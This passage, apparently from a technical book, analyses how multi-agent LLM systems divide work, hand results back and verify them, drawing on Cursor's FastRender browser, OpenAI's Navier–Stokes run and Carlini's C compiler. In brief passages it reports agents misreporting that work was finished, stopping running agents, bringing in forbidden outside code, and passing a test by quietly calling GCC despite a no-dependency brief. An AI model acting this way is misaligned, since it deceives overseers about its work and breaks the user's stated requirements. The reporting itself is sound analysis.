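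The team therefore merged the planner into the executor, let it run continuously and dropped the judge. The executor no longer had to wait for every worker or stick to an old plan. But it now had nine jobs, including exploring the code, starting tasks, reviewing and editing code, merging results and deciding when the work was done. It began to pause at random, stop agents that were still running and do the workers' tasks itself. It also created too few tasks and reported that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many roles at once.

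The fifth design is the tree of planners, subplanners and workers. The root planner writes no code and has no information about which worker picks up a task. A planner whose area is too large hands part of it to a subplanner, which is then fully responsible for that part. Each worker has its own copy of the code and no contact with other workers. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) records a demonstration in which one such tree had nine planners and 111 active tasks.

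Lin's account is useful because it includes the failures, but it describes one team's experience rather than an experiment. The models changed during the project, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and the team didn't run the five designs on the same task with the same budget. The posts give few measurements of how much worse the rejected designs were, except for the lock. Some of those designs might have worked with a better prompt or a later model.

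### Handoffs, merging and tolerated errors

In the final design, a worker returns one handoff to the planner that requested the task. It contains the result, concerns, findings, feedback and any departures from the plan. The harness delivers it as a new message, even to a planner that has already finished, so the planner can respond with more tasks. This moves information up the tree without a meeting of all the agents. In the payment move, the refunds worker's assumption about cents would belong under concerns.

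The workers' changes still have to end up in one codebase. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a merge conflict occurs when two commits alter the same lines in incompatible ways. Cursor originally had an integrator agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits an hour, it would have had 3.6 seconds for each. The team removed it and let workers merge their own changes. Lin told Willison that most commits had no conflicts, because the planners had divided the work into areas that rarely overlapped.

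The team also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole system, as workers abandoned their own tasks to fix the same error and many got in each other's way. Once the team allowed small errors, other agents usually fixed them within a few commits, and according to Lin the error rate stayed low and steady.

The strict rule fails at this scale, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose 5% of 1,000 commits an hour introduce an error, and each error lasts six minutes. On average, the code contains 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 errors. If they arise independently, the chance of finding none at a given moment is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, so agents allowed to work only on error-free code would hardly ever work. But the number of errors stays near five as long as fixes keep pace. For a release, Lin suggests a separate copy of the code that an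 agent regularly cleans up.

This only works for errors that other agents will notice, such as code that doesn't compile. The code that issues the 20-cent refund compiles and passes each worker's tests, so the error could remain indefinitely.

Agents dealt with some prerequisites in ways the developers hadn't planned. One agent needed the JavaScript engine that others were still writing, so it brought in an existing engine, QuickJS, planning to remove it later. Agents also switched off JavaScript in the browser while the engine was incomplete. Lin's instructions told them to build the browser from scratch but didn't specify which outside code they could use. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which fixed the problem.

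The agents also shared machines, and hundreds of them compiling one large program overloaded the disk. When a later run split the program into many self-contained packages, agents spent much less time waiting for compilation, and throughput rose severalfold. The structure of the code had limited how many agents could work on it at once.

Lin puts the peak at about 1,000 commits an hour and the week's total at 10 million tool calls, with no human intervention after the start. In the interview with Willison, Lin gave a peak of about 2,000 simultaneous agents, with around 300 on each machine. The peak commit rate can't have lasted long, because the project had nearly 30,000 commits, an average of only about 180 an hour even if all of them fell within that week.

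### What outsiders found in the code

These figures all measure activity and come from the company that built the system. The code is public, so others could check what the activity produced. In Willison's interview, with JavaScript switched off, the browser displayed usable GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN pages, though a little slowly.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) is the most systematic examination. The firm, which sells this kind of analysis, estimated that writing as much code by hand would take about 110 person-years. It scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in code that scores 4. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because its components depend heavily on one another.

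That last score matters for coordination because a change in one part of code like this is more likely to break another part, which makes the next round of work harder to divide. Having few merge conflicts means that agents seldom edited the same lines, but two pieces of code can depend on each other without sharing any lines. The analysis measured the code's structure and didn't test how well the browser follows web standards. Its benchmark also consists of ordinary commercial systems, whereas Cursor presented FastRender as an experiment and never meant it for production.

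Critics on the forum Hacker News were harsher. One commenter, polyglotfacto, wrote that the architecture of the loop that draws pages "makes zero sense" and doesn't follow web standards. The commenter wanted human experts to own parts of the code and review them regularly, and argued that a judge agent is no substitute for this. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, acknowledged that the published code had contained build errors, since fixed, and agreed that some core components shouldn't come from outside libraries.

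The project showed that hundreds of agents can work on one codebase for a week without bringing each other to a standstill. Cursor never tested whether a smaller team, or one agent with more time, would have produced better code for the same money.

### One orchestrator, a team of equals or a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these arrangements under controlled conditions. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six benchmarks each, with the same tools, the same prompts and a matched computing budget. This gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

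- Independent workers never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Equals exchange messages with each other over several rounds and settle on an answer together.
- An orchestrator divides the task among workers and reads their results, over one or more rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the benchmarks, and the change relative to it for three of the teams:

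| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent workers | Equals | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

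The orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis but cut it from 56.8% to 28.2% in Minecraft. It also lowered success from 34.4% to 27.8% on the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks. The average change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

The logs show why the two extremes differ. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The orchestrator split this among three workers, assigning one to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third worker had useful work. In the financial tasks, one worker could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations, and each could start without another's results.

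Coordination also used up the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a team with an orchestrator took 27.7. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, or about 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team if spread evenly. Giving both the same budget is a fair way to isolate the effect of coordination, but it leaves out one of the main reasons to delegate, which is to put more work into a task than one agent can manage. The 90.2% gain and the average of −0.3% are compatible because Anthropic's team could use more tokens than its single agent and Kim's teams couldn't.

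Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when a team is worth having. Leaving aside a small term for overlapping work, the benefit of adding agents in this model is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the model predicts that extra agents do harm.

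The evidence for the 45% threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but the 0.236 that creates the threshold doesn't pass their strictest checks. The term that does pass shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. Some results are also exceptions to the threshold. A team of equals helped on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and the orchestrator hurt performance on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34.4%.

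The model identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back from the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. These combinations came from benchmarks that were also used in the fitting. The model was much less accurate at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark, which is what a developer with a new kind of task would need.

The study's error "amplification" factors, 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The number of failed tasks changed far less. Averaged over tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, teams with an orchestrator 46.3%, and independent workers 37.0%. Independent workers therefore failed 1.18 times as often as single agents (63.0% against 53.4%).

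These results are a good reason to start with a single agent. It keeps everything it has learned in one place, which matters most when each step depends on the one before. Models have also improved a lot since the study, in which the strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If something like the 45% threshold holds, better models will push more tasks above it, and teams will help with fewer of today's tasks. Teams may still help with harder or larger tasks that people wouldn't have given to an agent before.

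Agents working as equals also did better in Kim's study than at Cursor, beating the orchestrator on web research, office tasks and Minecraft. But Kim's agents discussed one task and agreed on an answer, and discussion can correct a wrong answer. Cursor's agents had to divide a huge project among themselves and take responsibility for its hard parts, which discussion doesn't assign to anyone.

When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. This complicates the view, supported by the previous section's analysis of failures, that the orchestrator is the weak point. Web research may be a special case, since much of its difficulty is in the searching. A weak orchestrator can do more damage when a bad division of the task makes the workers' results incompatible.

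### How many agents can work together

The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

for a team of $n$ agents, which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. On a fixed budget, they concluded, each agent has too little room to reason once the team grows beyond three or four. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from an orchestrator with more than five.

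Cursor could run hundreds of agents because its budget grew with the team and its workers didn't talk to each other. A planner with 20 isolated workers has only 20 lines of communication, compared with 190 among 20 equal agents that all message each other.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) studied team size in web development and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams as coordination came to dominate. A smaller team may still use fewer tokens in total, because the total is the use per agent times the number of agents. If growing from four agents to eight cut each agent's use from 100,000 tokens to 80,000, the total would still rise from 400,000 to 640,000. Whether the larger team is worth the extra tokens depends on how much faster or better it works, which tokens per agent don't measure.

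### When the orchestrator gets stuck

Even when a task is well divided, agents can deadlock, meaning that none can proceed because each needs something that another has. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (2026), Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir tested whether an orchestrator could get agents out of a similar situation, which they call coordination stagnation.

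They used a logic puzzle about four houses in a row, each with one person, color, pet and drink. All the agents know that the bird lives in house 1, that Bob drinks tea in the blue house 2, and that Carol drinks coffee in house 3. Each agent also has two clues of its own:

- Agent A knows that Alice lives in the red house, and that the milk drinker owns the bird.
- Agent B knows that the green house is immediately to the right of the blue one, and that the dog lives next door to Bob.
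- Agent C knows that David doesn't live in house 1, and that the fish isn't in the yellow house.

The orchestrator sees a shared list of the remaining possibilities but not these six clues. In each round, it chooses an agent and a question. Osama and colleagues ran the puzzle with language models as the three agents, giving them the clues either in plain English or in a logical notation. They also ran it with logic programs that draw only conclusions their own clues support.

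| Agents | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Steps that stayed within the agent's role | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in English | 48 | 13 | 88.9% | Yes |
| Language models, clues in logical notation | 40 | 14 | 81.0% | Yes |
| Logic programs | 31 | 5 | 100% | No |

With the logic programs, the orchestrator kept asking similar questions until the harness ended the run. Two modified versions of the programs also stalled. The language models finished partly because they overstepped their roles, ruling out possibilities when their own clues didn't justify it. They did this four times with the English clues and twelve times with the logical notation. These guesses happened to fit the solution, unlike the guess about units in the payment move.

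The orchestrator couldn't find a useful question even though the harness had detected the stall. The harness counted the rounds without progress, included the count in the orchestrator's prompt and triggered new planning when the count got high.

Asking the agents about every open question in a fixed rotation should be enough to solve the puzzle, provided that each agent draws every conclusion available to it. Agent C can infer that Alice lives in house 1, since Bob and Carol live elsewhere and David is excluded. Agent A can then infer that house 1 is red and has the milk, and Agent B can infer that house 3 is green and has the dog. That leaves yellow for house 4, so Agent C can place the fish in house 2. Osama and colleagues don't report testing a fixed rotation, so the stall could come from the orchestrator's choices or from logic programs that returned too little in each round. They used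 only one puzzle, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

According to the paper's introduction, the system did solve the puzzle after symbolic checks and plan reviews were added, but the main results don't include those runs. If the agents don't have to keep their clues separate, a simpler remedy could be for the harness to give all six clues to one agent when it detects a stall.

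## Combining results on the way up

When its subagents report back, an orchestrator has to combine their handoffs into one result. This synthesis can involve four jobs, and each can lose something different.

The simplest is joining parts that should fit together, such as the new checkout, refund and notice code. The orchestrator doesn't have to leave anything out, but the parts may turn out not to fit, as with the 20-cent refund. (At Cursor, workers took over this job when a single integrator agent couldn't keep up.)

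An orchestrator may also have to choose among competing proposals. If three workers each propose a way to handle declined cards, the code sub-orchestrator picks one. When only one of the proposals works, the sub-orchestrator may discard it.

Merging overlapping evidence requires knowing where each piece came from. Suppose two workers search for past outages at the new provider, and one finds eight while the other finds six. If four outages appear in both lists, they found ten in total, not fourteen. The orchestrator can only get this count if the handoffs identify each outage and its source.

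Resolving contradictions is usually the hardest part of combining results. When two workers disagree, the orchestrator has to find out whether one is wrong or both are right about different things. Writing a vague sentence that fits both handoffs is easier, but it hides the disagreement from agents further up.

### How a summary can hide a disagreement

Suppose the shop has 60,000 customers, and the root has to decide whether to close the shop's account with the old provider at the end of the month. Keeping it open costs $500 a month, but the provider deletes the shop's data once the account closes. The root asks the records sub-orchestrator whether the old customer records can be converted.

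Two workers have tested the conversion. The history worker converted 500 records from the past two years without a failure, and it reports that conversion works. The subscriptions worker tried 40 accounts from before 2019, and 31 failed because they lack a customer number that the new provider requires and only the old provider has. About 3,000 customers have accounts this old, so if the sample is typical, roughly 2,300 of them can't be converted yet.

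The sub-orchestrator combines the two samples and finds that 509 of 540 conversions succeeded, or 94%. It tells the root that the records convert well and that some older accounts may need cleaning up. Neither statement is false, but the root then closes the account, and the shop permanently loses the missing customer numbers. If the root had seen the subscriptions worker's handoff, it would probably have paid for another month.

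A structured handoff, which has fixed fields, makes this kind of loss less likely. The two workers could have written:

| Field | History worker | Subscriptions worker |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Records from the past two years convert | Most accounts from before 2019 don't convert |
| Evidence | 500 of 500 succeeded; log of the run | 31 of 40 failed, all without a customer number; log of the run |
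| Confidence | High for recent records | High that many fail, moderate about the exact share |
| Open points | Older records not tested | Can the old provider export the missing numbers? |

The claims are now clearly about different records, so the sub-orchestrator has no reason to average them. It can pass both to the root in a few lines, along with the open point, which shows that the shop still needs the old provider. The evidence field also preserves provenance, the trail from a claim back to the agent and material behind it. If the root needs to check a claim, it can open the log.

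The experimental evidence for structured handoffs is weaker than this example suggests. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 tasks and had a successor continue from the same half-finished code. The successor received either the code alone, the full log of the earlier work, a free-form summary or a structured note. The note had fields for changed files, test evidence, uncertainty and the risk of undoing changes, and software filled in some of them from the log. With the model Qwen as successor, the results were:

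| Successor received | Tasks solved | Median actions and observations |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Code and full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Code and free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Code and structured note | 50.8% | 55 |

Successor agents given any record of the earlier work had much less to rediscover, but the structured note did no better than the free-form summary. Results were similar with two other successor models. However, each successor took over from only one agent and could check the code itself. The experiment didn't test an orchestrator merging several handoffs, where fixed fields should help most because they keep different workers' claims apart.

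### Summaries made of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into the problems of repeated summarizing in 2021, before LLM agents were common. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Most books needed three levels above the passages. The final summary reduced roughly 120,000 tokens of text to at most 384.

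People who had read the books rated just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, but its average rating was well below that of human summaries. The full-book summaries were rated lower than the summaries at any single step because errors from every level accumulated.

Some errors began at the lowest level of summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for "her hand", and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. During training, people judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so a higher-level summary that repeated this error would have counted as accurate.

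Other information was lost without a clear mistake in any one summary. If resentment between two characters builds up through small details, each detail may be too minor for its chapter summary, even though the resentment is a major theme of the book. Wu and colleagues point out that a reader can trace an isolated fact down the tree to the original passage. A theme spread over fifty passages has no single source passage, and if every summary leaves it out, the reader has no statement of it to trace.

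A model today can read most novels in one go, but a root orchestrator over 100 workers still reads summaries of work it never saw, much as GPT-3 did with novels.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured how much of a text survives when models pass it along a chain. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. A fresh copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 facts survived, and most of the loss came within the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain. Quotes, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" had half-lives of one to three steps.

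No agent hierarchy is 100 layers deep, but a half-life of one step means about half the hedges are gone after a single relay. The prompt also didn't explain what the information was for, and an orchestrator that asks specifically about doubts would probably keep more of them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly studied chains of translations, found that more restrictive prompts reduced distortion, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random.

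The chains also changed how confident the texts sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners whose assertiveness ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 10-point scale. After 100 steps, all ten had settled near 4.4, so a reader could barely tell from the wording which claims had started out uncertain. In another experiment, an average of only 0.9 of a text's three viewpoints on data privacy survived. People who read relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

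*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) found a related problem in a system that interviews a person and then answers questions on their behalf. The system stored facts, inferences and uncertain claims in the same way, then presented them all with equal confidence. With a separate confidence field, an agent would at least not have to guess certainty from tone.

### Going back to the record

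The loss in these chains could come from changing agents, having too little space or summarizing repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these causes with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to work out. A 300-character note could state all the rules of a game, and agents that received such a note nearly always scored well.

In the basic chain, eight agents each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. Liu compared this with one agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything. All six models learned less in the chain. For most of them, eight agents in a row got about as far as one agent did in four rounds. Liu then changed one thing at a time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where the chain lost most, the average scores out of 5 over the last four rounds were:

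| What the next agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and the latest round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round (one agent throughout) | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not lower the score. Fitting everything into 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record lowered it by another 1.82, about 70% of the total loss. That share is probably a little high, because Liu picked the games where this model lost the most points. Over all 56 games, writing from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61%. With a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it recovered only 40% of the loss on that model's ten worst games.

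Telling the agents to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open didn't help. The score was 1.57, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note. Longer notes did help, with a score of 3.83 at 1,500 characters. Liu's explanation is that some rules only become visible over several rounds. An agent that has seen one round doesn't know which of its observations will matter, so it leaves out ones that a later agent would need to combine with its own.

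The same thing can happen between branches of a hierarchy. In the case of the 20-cent refund, either sub-orchestrator could easily leave out its worker's unit, because the units matter only when the two results are combined. A structured handoff wouldn't prevent this unless it had a field for assumptions, such as units, that seem too obvious to mention. A structured handoff works better for the disagreement about old accounts, because the subscriptions worker already had a finding to report.

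Liu recommends keeping the full record in storage, where it takes up no context, and letting the agent that writes each new summary consult it. With 100 workers, an orchestrator that read every full record would lose most of the benefit of delegating. It could read the handoffs first and open the full records when two claims conflict or a decision can't be undone, such as closing the old provider's account. But more detail doesn't always help. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can have trouble using even messages that contain all the necessary information.

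### Choosing among rival answers

An orchestrator with several answers to the same question can pick the most common one. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this discards a correct answer, using sets of eight answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. A single answer was right 35.7% of the time, and the most common answer was right 45.9% of the time. At least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time, so voting discarded a correct answer in about 15% of cases.

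When the same model was asked to read all eight solutions and write a final one, it scored 44.9%, no better than voting. Training it to do this with reinforcement learning raised the score to 50.0%, which closes about a quarter of the gap between voting and always recognizing a correct answer. The gains were largest when no answer had many votes. The trained model could also combine correct steps from several failed attempts, which voting can't do.

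Votes are also less informative when the voters share weaknesses. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how agents with similar training can converge on the same wrong answer for similar reasons and outvote a correct minority. As with the overlapping outage reports, five agents that make the same mistake provide little more evidence than one. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, got better results than a simple majority by accounting for how models differ and how their answers are correlated.

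Discussion can also fail to find the right minority answer, even when the agent that has it can explain its reasoning. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of four agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent had NASA's explanations of how useful each item was. The team's error was 79% higher than the expert's alone, and 82% higher when the team was told who the expert was.

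In the transcripts, agents often compromised. In one, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew had landed on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent suggested moving it up to about eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. But compromising also meant that an agent that tried to sabotage the ranking did little damage. These teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small models by 2026 standards.

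Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Best member alone | Team | Team told who was strongest on each question | Perfect choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
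| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline result is that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1%. "Best member" here refers to the last column, which counts a question as correct if any member answered it correctly. The team trailed the best single model by only 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks, a gap too small to be meaningful with 100 questions, and was clearly worse only in mathematics. Teams that were told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but providing that information required knowing the correct answers.

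On these benchmarks, a developer who knows which model is best could use it alone and skip the discussion. An orchestrator that splits a task has a different advantage, because it often knows which worker looked at what. The records sub-orchestrator didn't need a vote to decide which report to trust on accounts from before 2019, because only one worker had tested those accounts.

### The Navier–Stokes run

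In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's account of how its agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

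The agents worked in groups and could send messages within their own group. People made most of the known decisions about what passed between groups:

- They chose the problems and gave different groups different versions of each. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to find a breakdown.
- They added easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it, with no outside force, in about 50 hours.
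- After seeing the Euler result, they decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave those agents the Euler solution.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, consolidate the most useful insights from each group, and used these in follow-up prompts.

The group that found the solution had received such prompts. In the New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the team's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The researchers also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.

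The agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started. If the Euler work began at the same time, they had at most about 38 hours to build on it. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. If the 10,000 agents in the successful group accounted for nearly all the messages and tokens, each sent about 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens on average, or 48,000 tokens per message.

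Even at 100 tokens per message, 2.7 million messages would total 270 million tokens, far more than a 1-million-token context window can hold. So the agents must have had some way of limiting what each one read. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the agents were organized within a group, so a group may have had orchestrators and sub-orchestrators, or a completely different structure. Between groups, the people and Codex did the work of an orchestrator.

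Codex had to choose among competing approaches and merge overlapping findings, so it could have lost an important idea that only one group had. OpenAI reports neither what Codex left out nor a comparison run without the shared insights, so it's unknown how much the synthesis contributed. A bad synthesis was less dangerous here than in the payment move, because it could waste time but couldn't pass as a solution. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify.

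A proof checker can't establish where ideas came from, and the origin of the ideas in OpenAI's work is in dispute. According to Quanta Magazine, that work relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also relied heavily on the strategy in their work on related problems, for which they had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. A handoff can link a claim to a log or a document, but an agent usually can't trace an idea that its model picked up in training.

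## Checking work with tests, proofs and votes

A verifier is anything used to decide whether work is acceptable, such as a test, a proof checker or a vote. It can check the work against the brief or against the original goal, and the two checks may give different results. In the payment move, the history worker met its brief, but the 20-cent refund was not what the shop owner wanted.

### How small error rates add up

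Large trees need checks more than small ones do, because every extra subtask is another chance to go wrong. If a task has 100 necessary subtasks and agents get each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 come out right in $0.99^{100}$ of runs, or about 37%.

Now add a check to each subtask that catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work. After a rejection, the agent tries once more, again with a 99% chance of success. Each subtask then comes out right with probability

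$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.9989$$

and all 100 come out right in about 90% of runs. False alarms would reduce this. If the check also rejected 5% of correct work, the figure would be about 85%, because some correct results would give way to second attempts that nobody checks.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But an agent that failed because of a bad brief will probably fail again with the same brief. If half the errors are of this kind, checking and retrying raise the success rate only from 37% to about 57%. The verifier may also have the same fault as the agent. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a case in which a check can be impaired by the same failing tool it should detect, and examines when a more resource-intensive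 check is worthwhile.

Errors can also be linked across subtasks. If all 100 workers were always right or wrong together, 99% of runs would succeed without any checks, but every subtask would be wrong in the other 1%. Some tasks don't need every part to be correct. A research report with 99 good sources and one bad one may still be useful, and Cursor's agents made faster progress once the team tolerated small errors.

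### A compiler built against tests

A test runs a piece of work on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), relied almost entirely on tests. Sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. They had no orchestrator, and each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

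The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

While many tests were failing, agents could also use them to divide the work, with each agent picking a different one to fix. Carlini designed the test software for agents rather than people. It printed only a few lines, to save context, and had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could tell whether it had broken something, but different agents got different samples. Sixteen independent 10% samples would cover about 81% of the tests.

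This division of labor stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one large test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If it didn't, the harness could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. Halving the candidates each time finds one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files.

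Some files worked individually but failed in pairs. These faults are harder to find because 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs. Carlini used delta debugging, which repeatedly shrinks a failing combination as long as it still fails.

Tests give little evidence of how a program handles inputs unlike the ones tested. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, discusses results in which the agents' compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random C program generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr considers the compiler more sophisticated than a student project but far below production compilers. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that it also accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. A test suite of only valid programs can't reveal this.

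The agents also passed one test in a way that violated Carlini's request for a compiler with no dependencies. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts up with a piece of code that has to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. The compiler therefore calls GCC for that piece. The kernel then starts, so a test that checks only for that will pass.

Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, even after Carlini added automatic checks on every change.

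### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof covers every possible input. Lean is a programming language in which people and agents can write mathematical statements and their proofs, and a small part of it called the kernel checks each step. In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" in ordinary programming, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds.

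Lean proofs also suit a hierarchy well. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) describes a platform that stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a theorem by relying on statements that nobody has proved yet, and these become tasks for other agents. Once agents have proved all of them, the original theorem is proved. Nobody can edit a statement after submission, so the statement an agent proves is the same one that other proofs rely on. If the payment move had worked this way, the refund code would have relied on an explicit statement that the history is in cents, and the history worker would have failed to prove it.

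But the kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the one people intended. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measured how often the two differ when a model translates ordinary math problems into Lean. Of 314 statements with accepted proofs, 73.6% were true and non-trivial, while 22.9% only equated something with itself. Many of the non-trivial ones stated a side fact instead of the answer. The paper estimates that only about 43% captured the original problem, a rough figure based on one person's audit of 45 examples.

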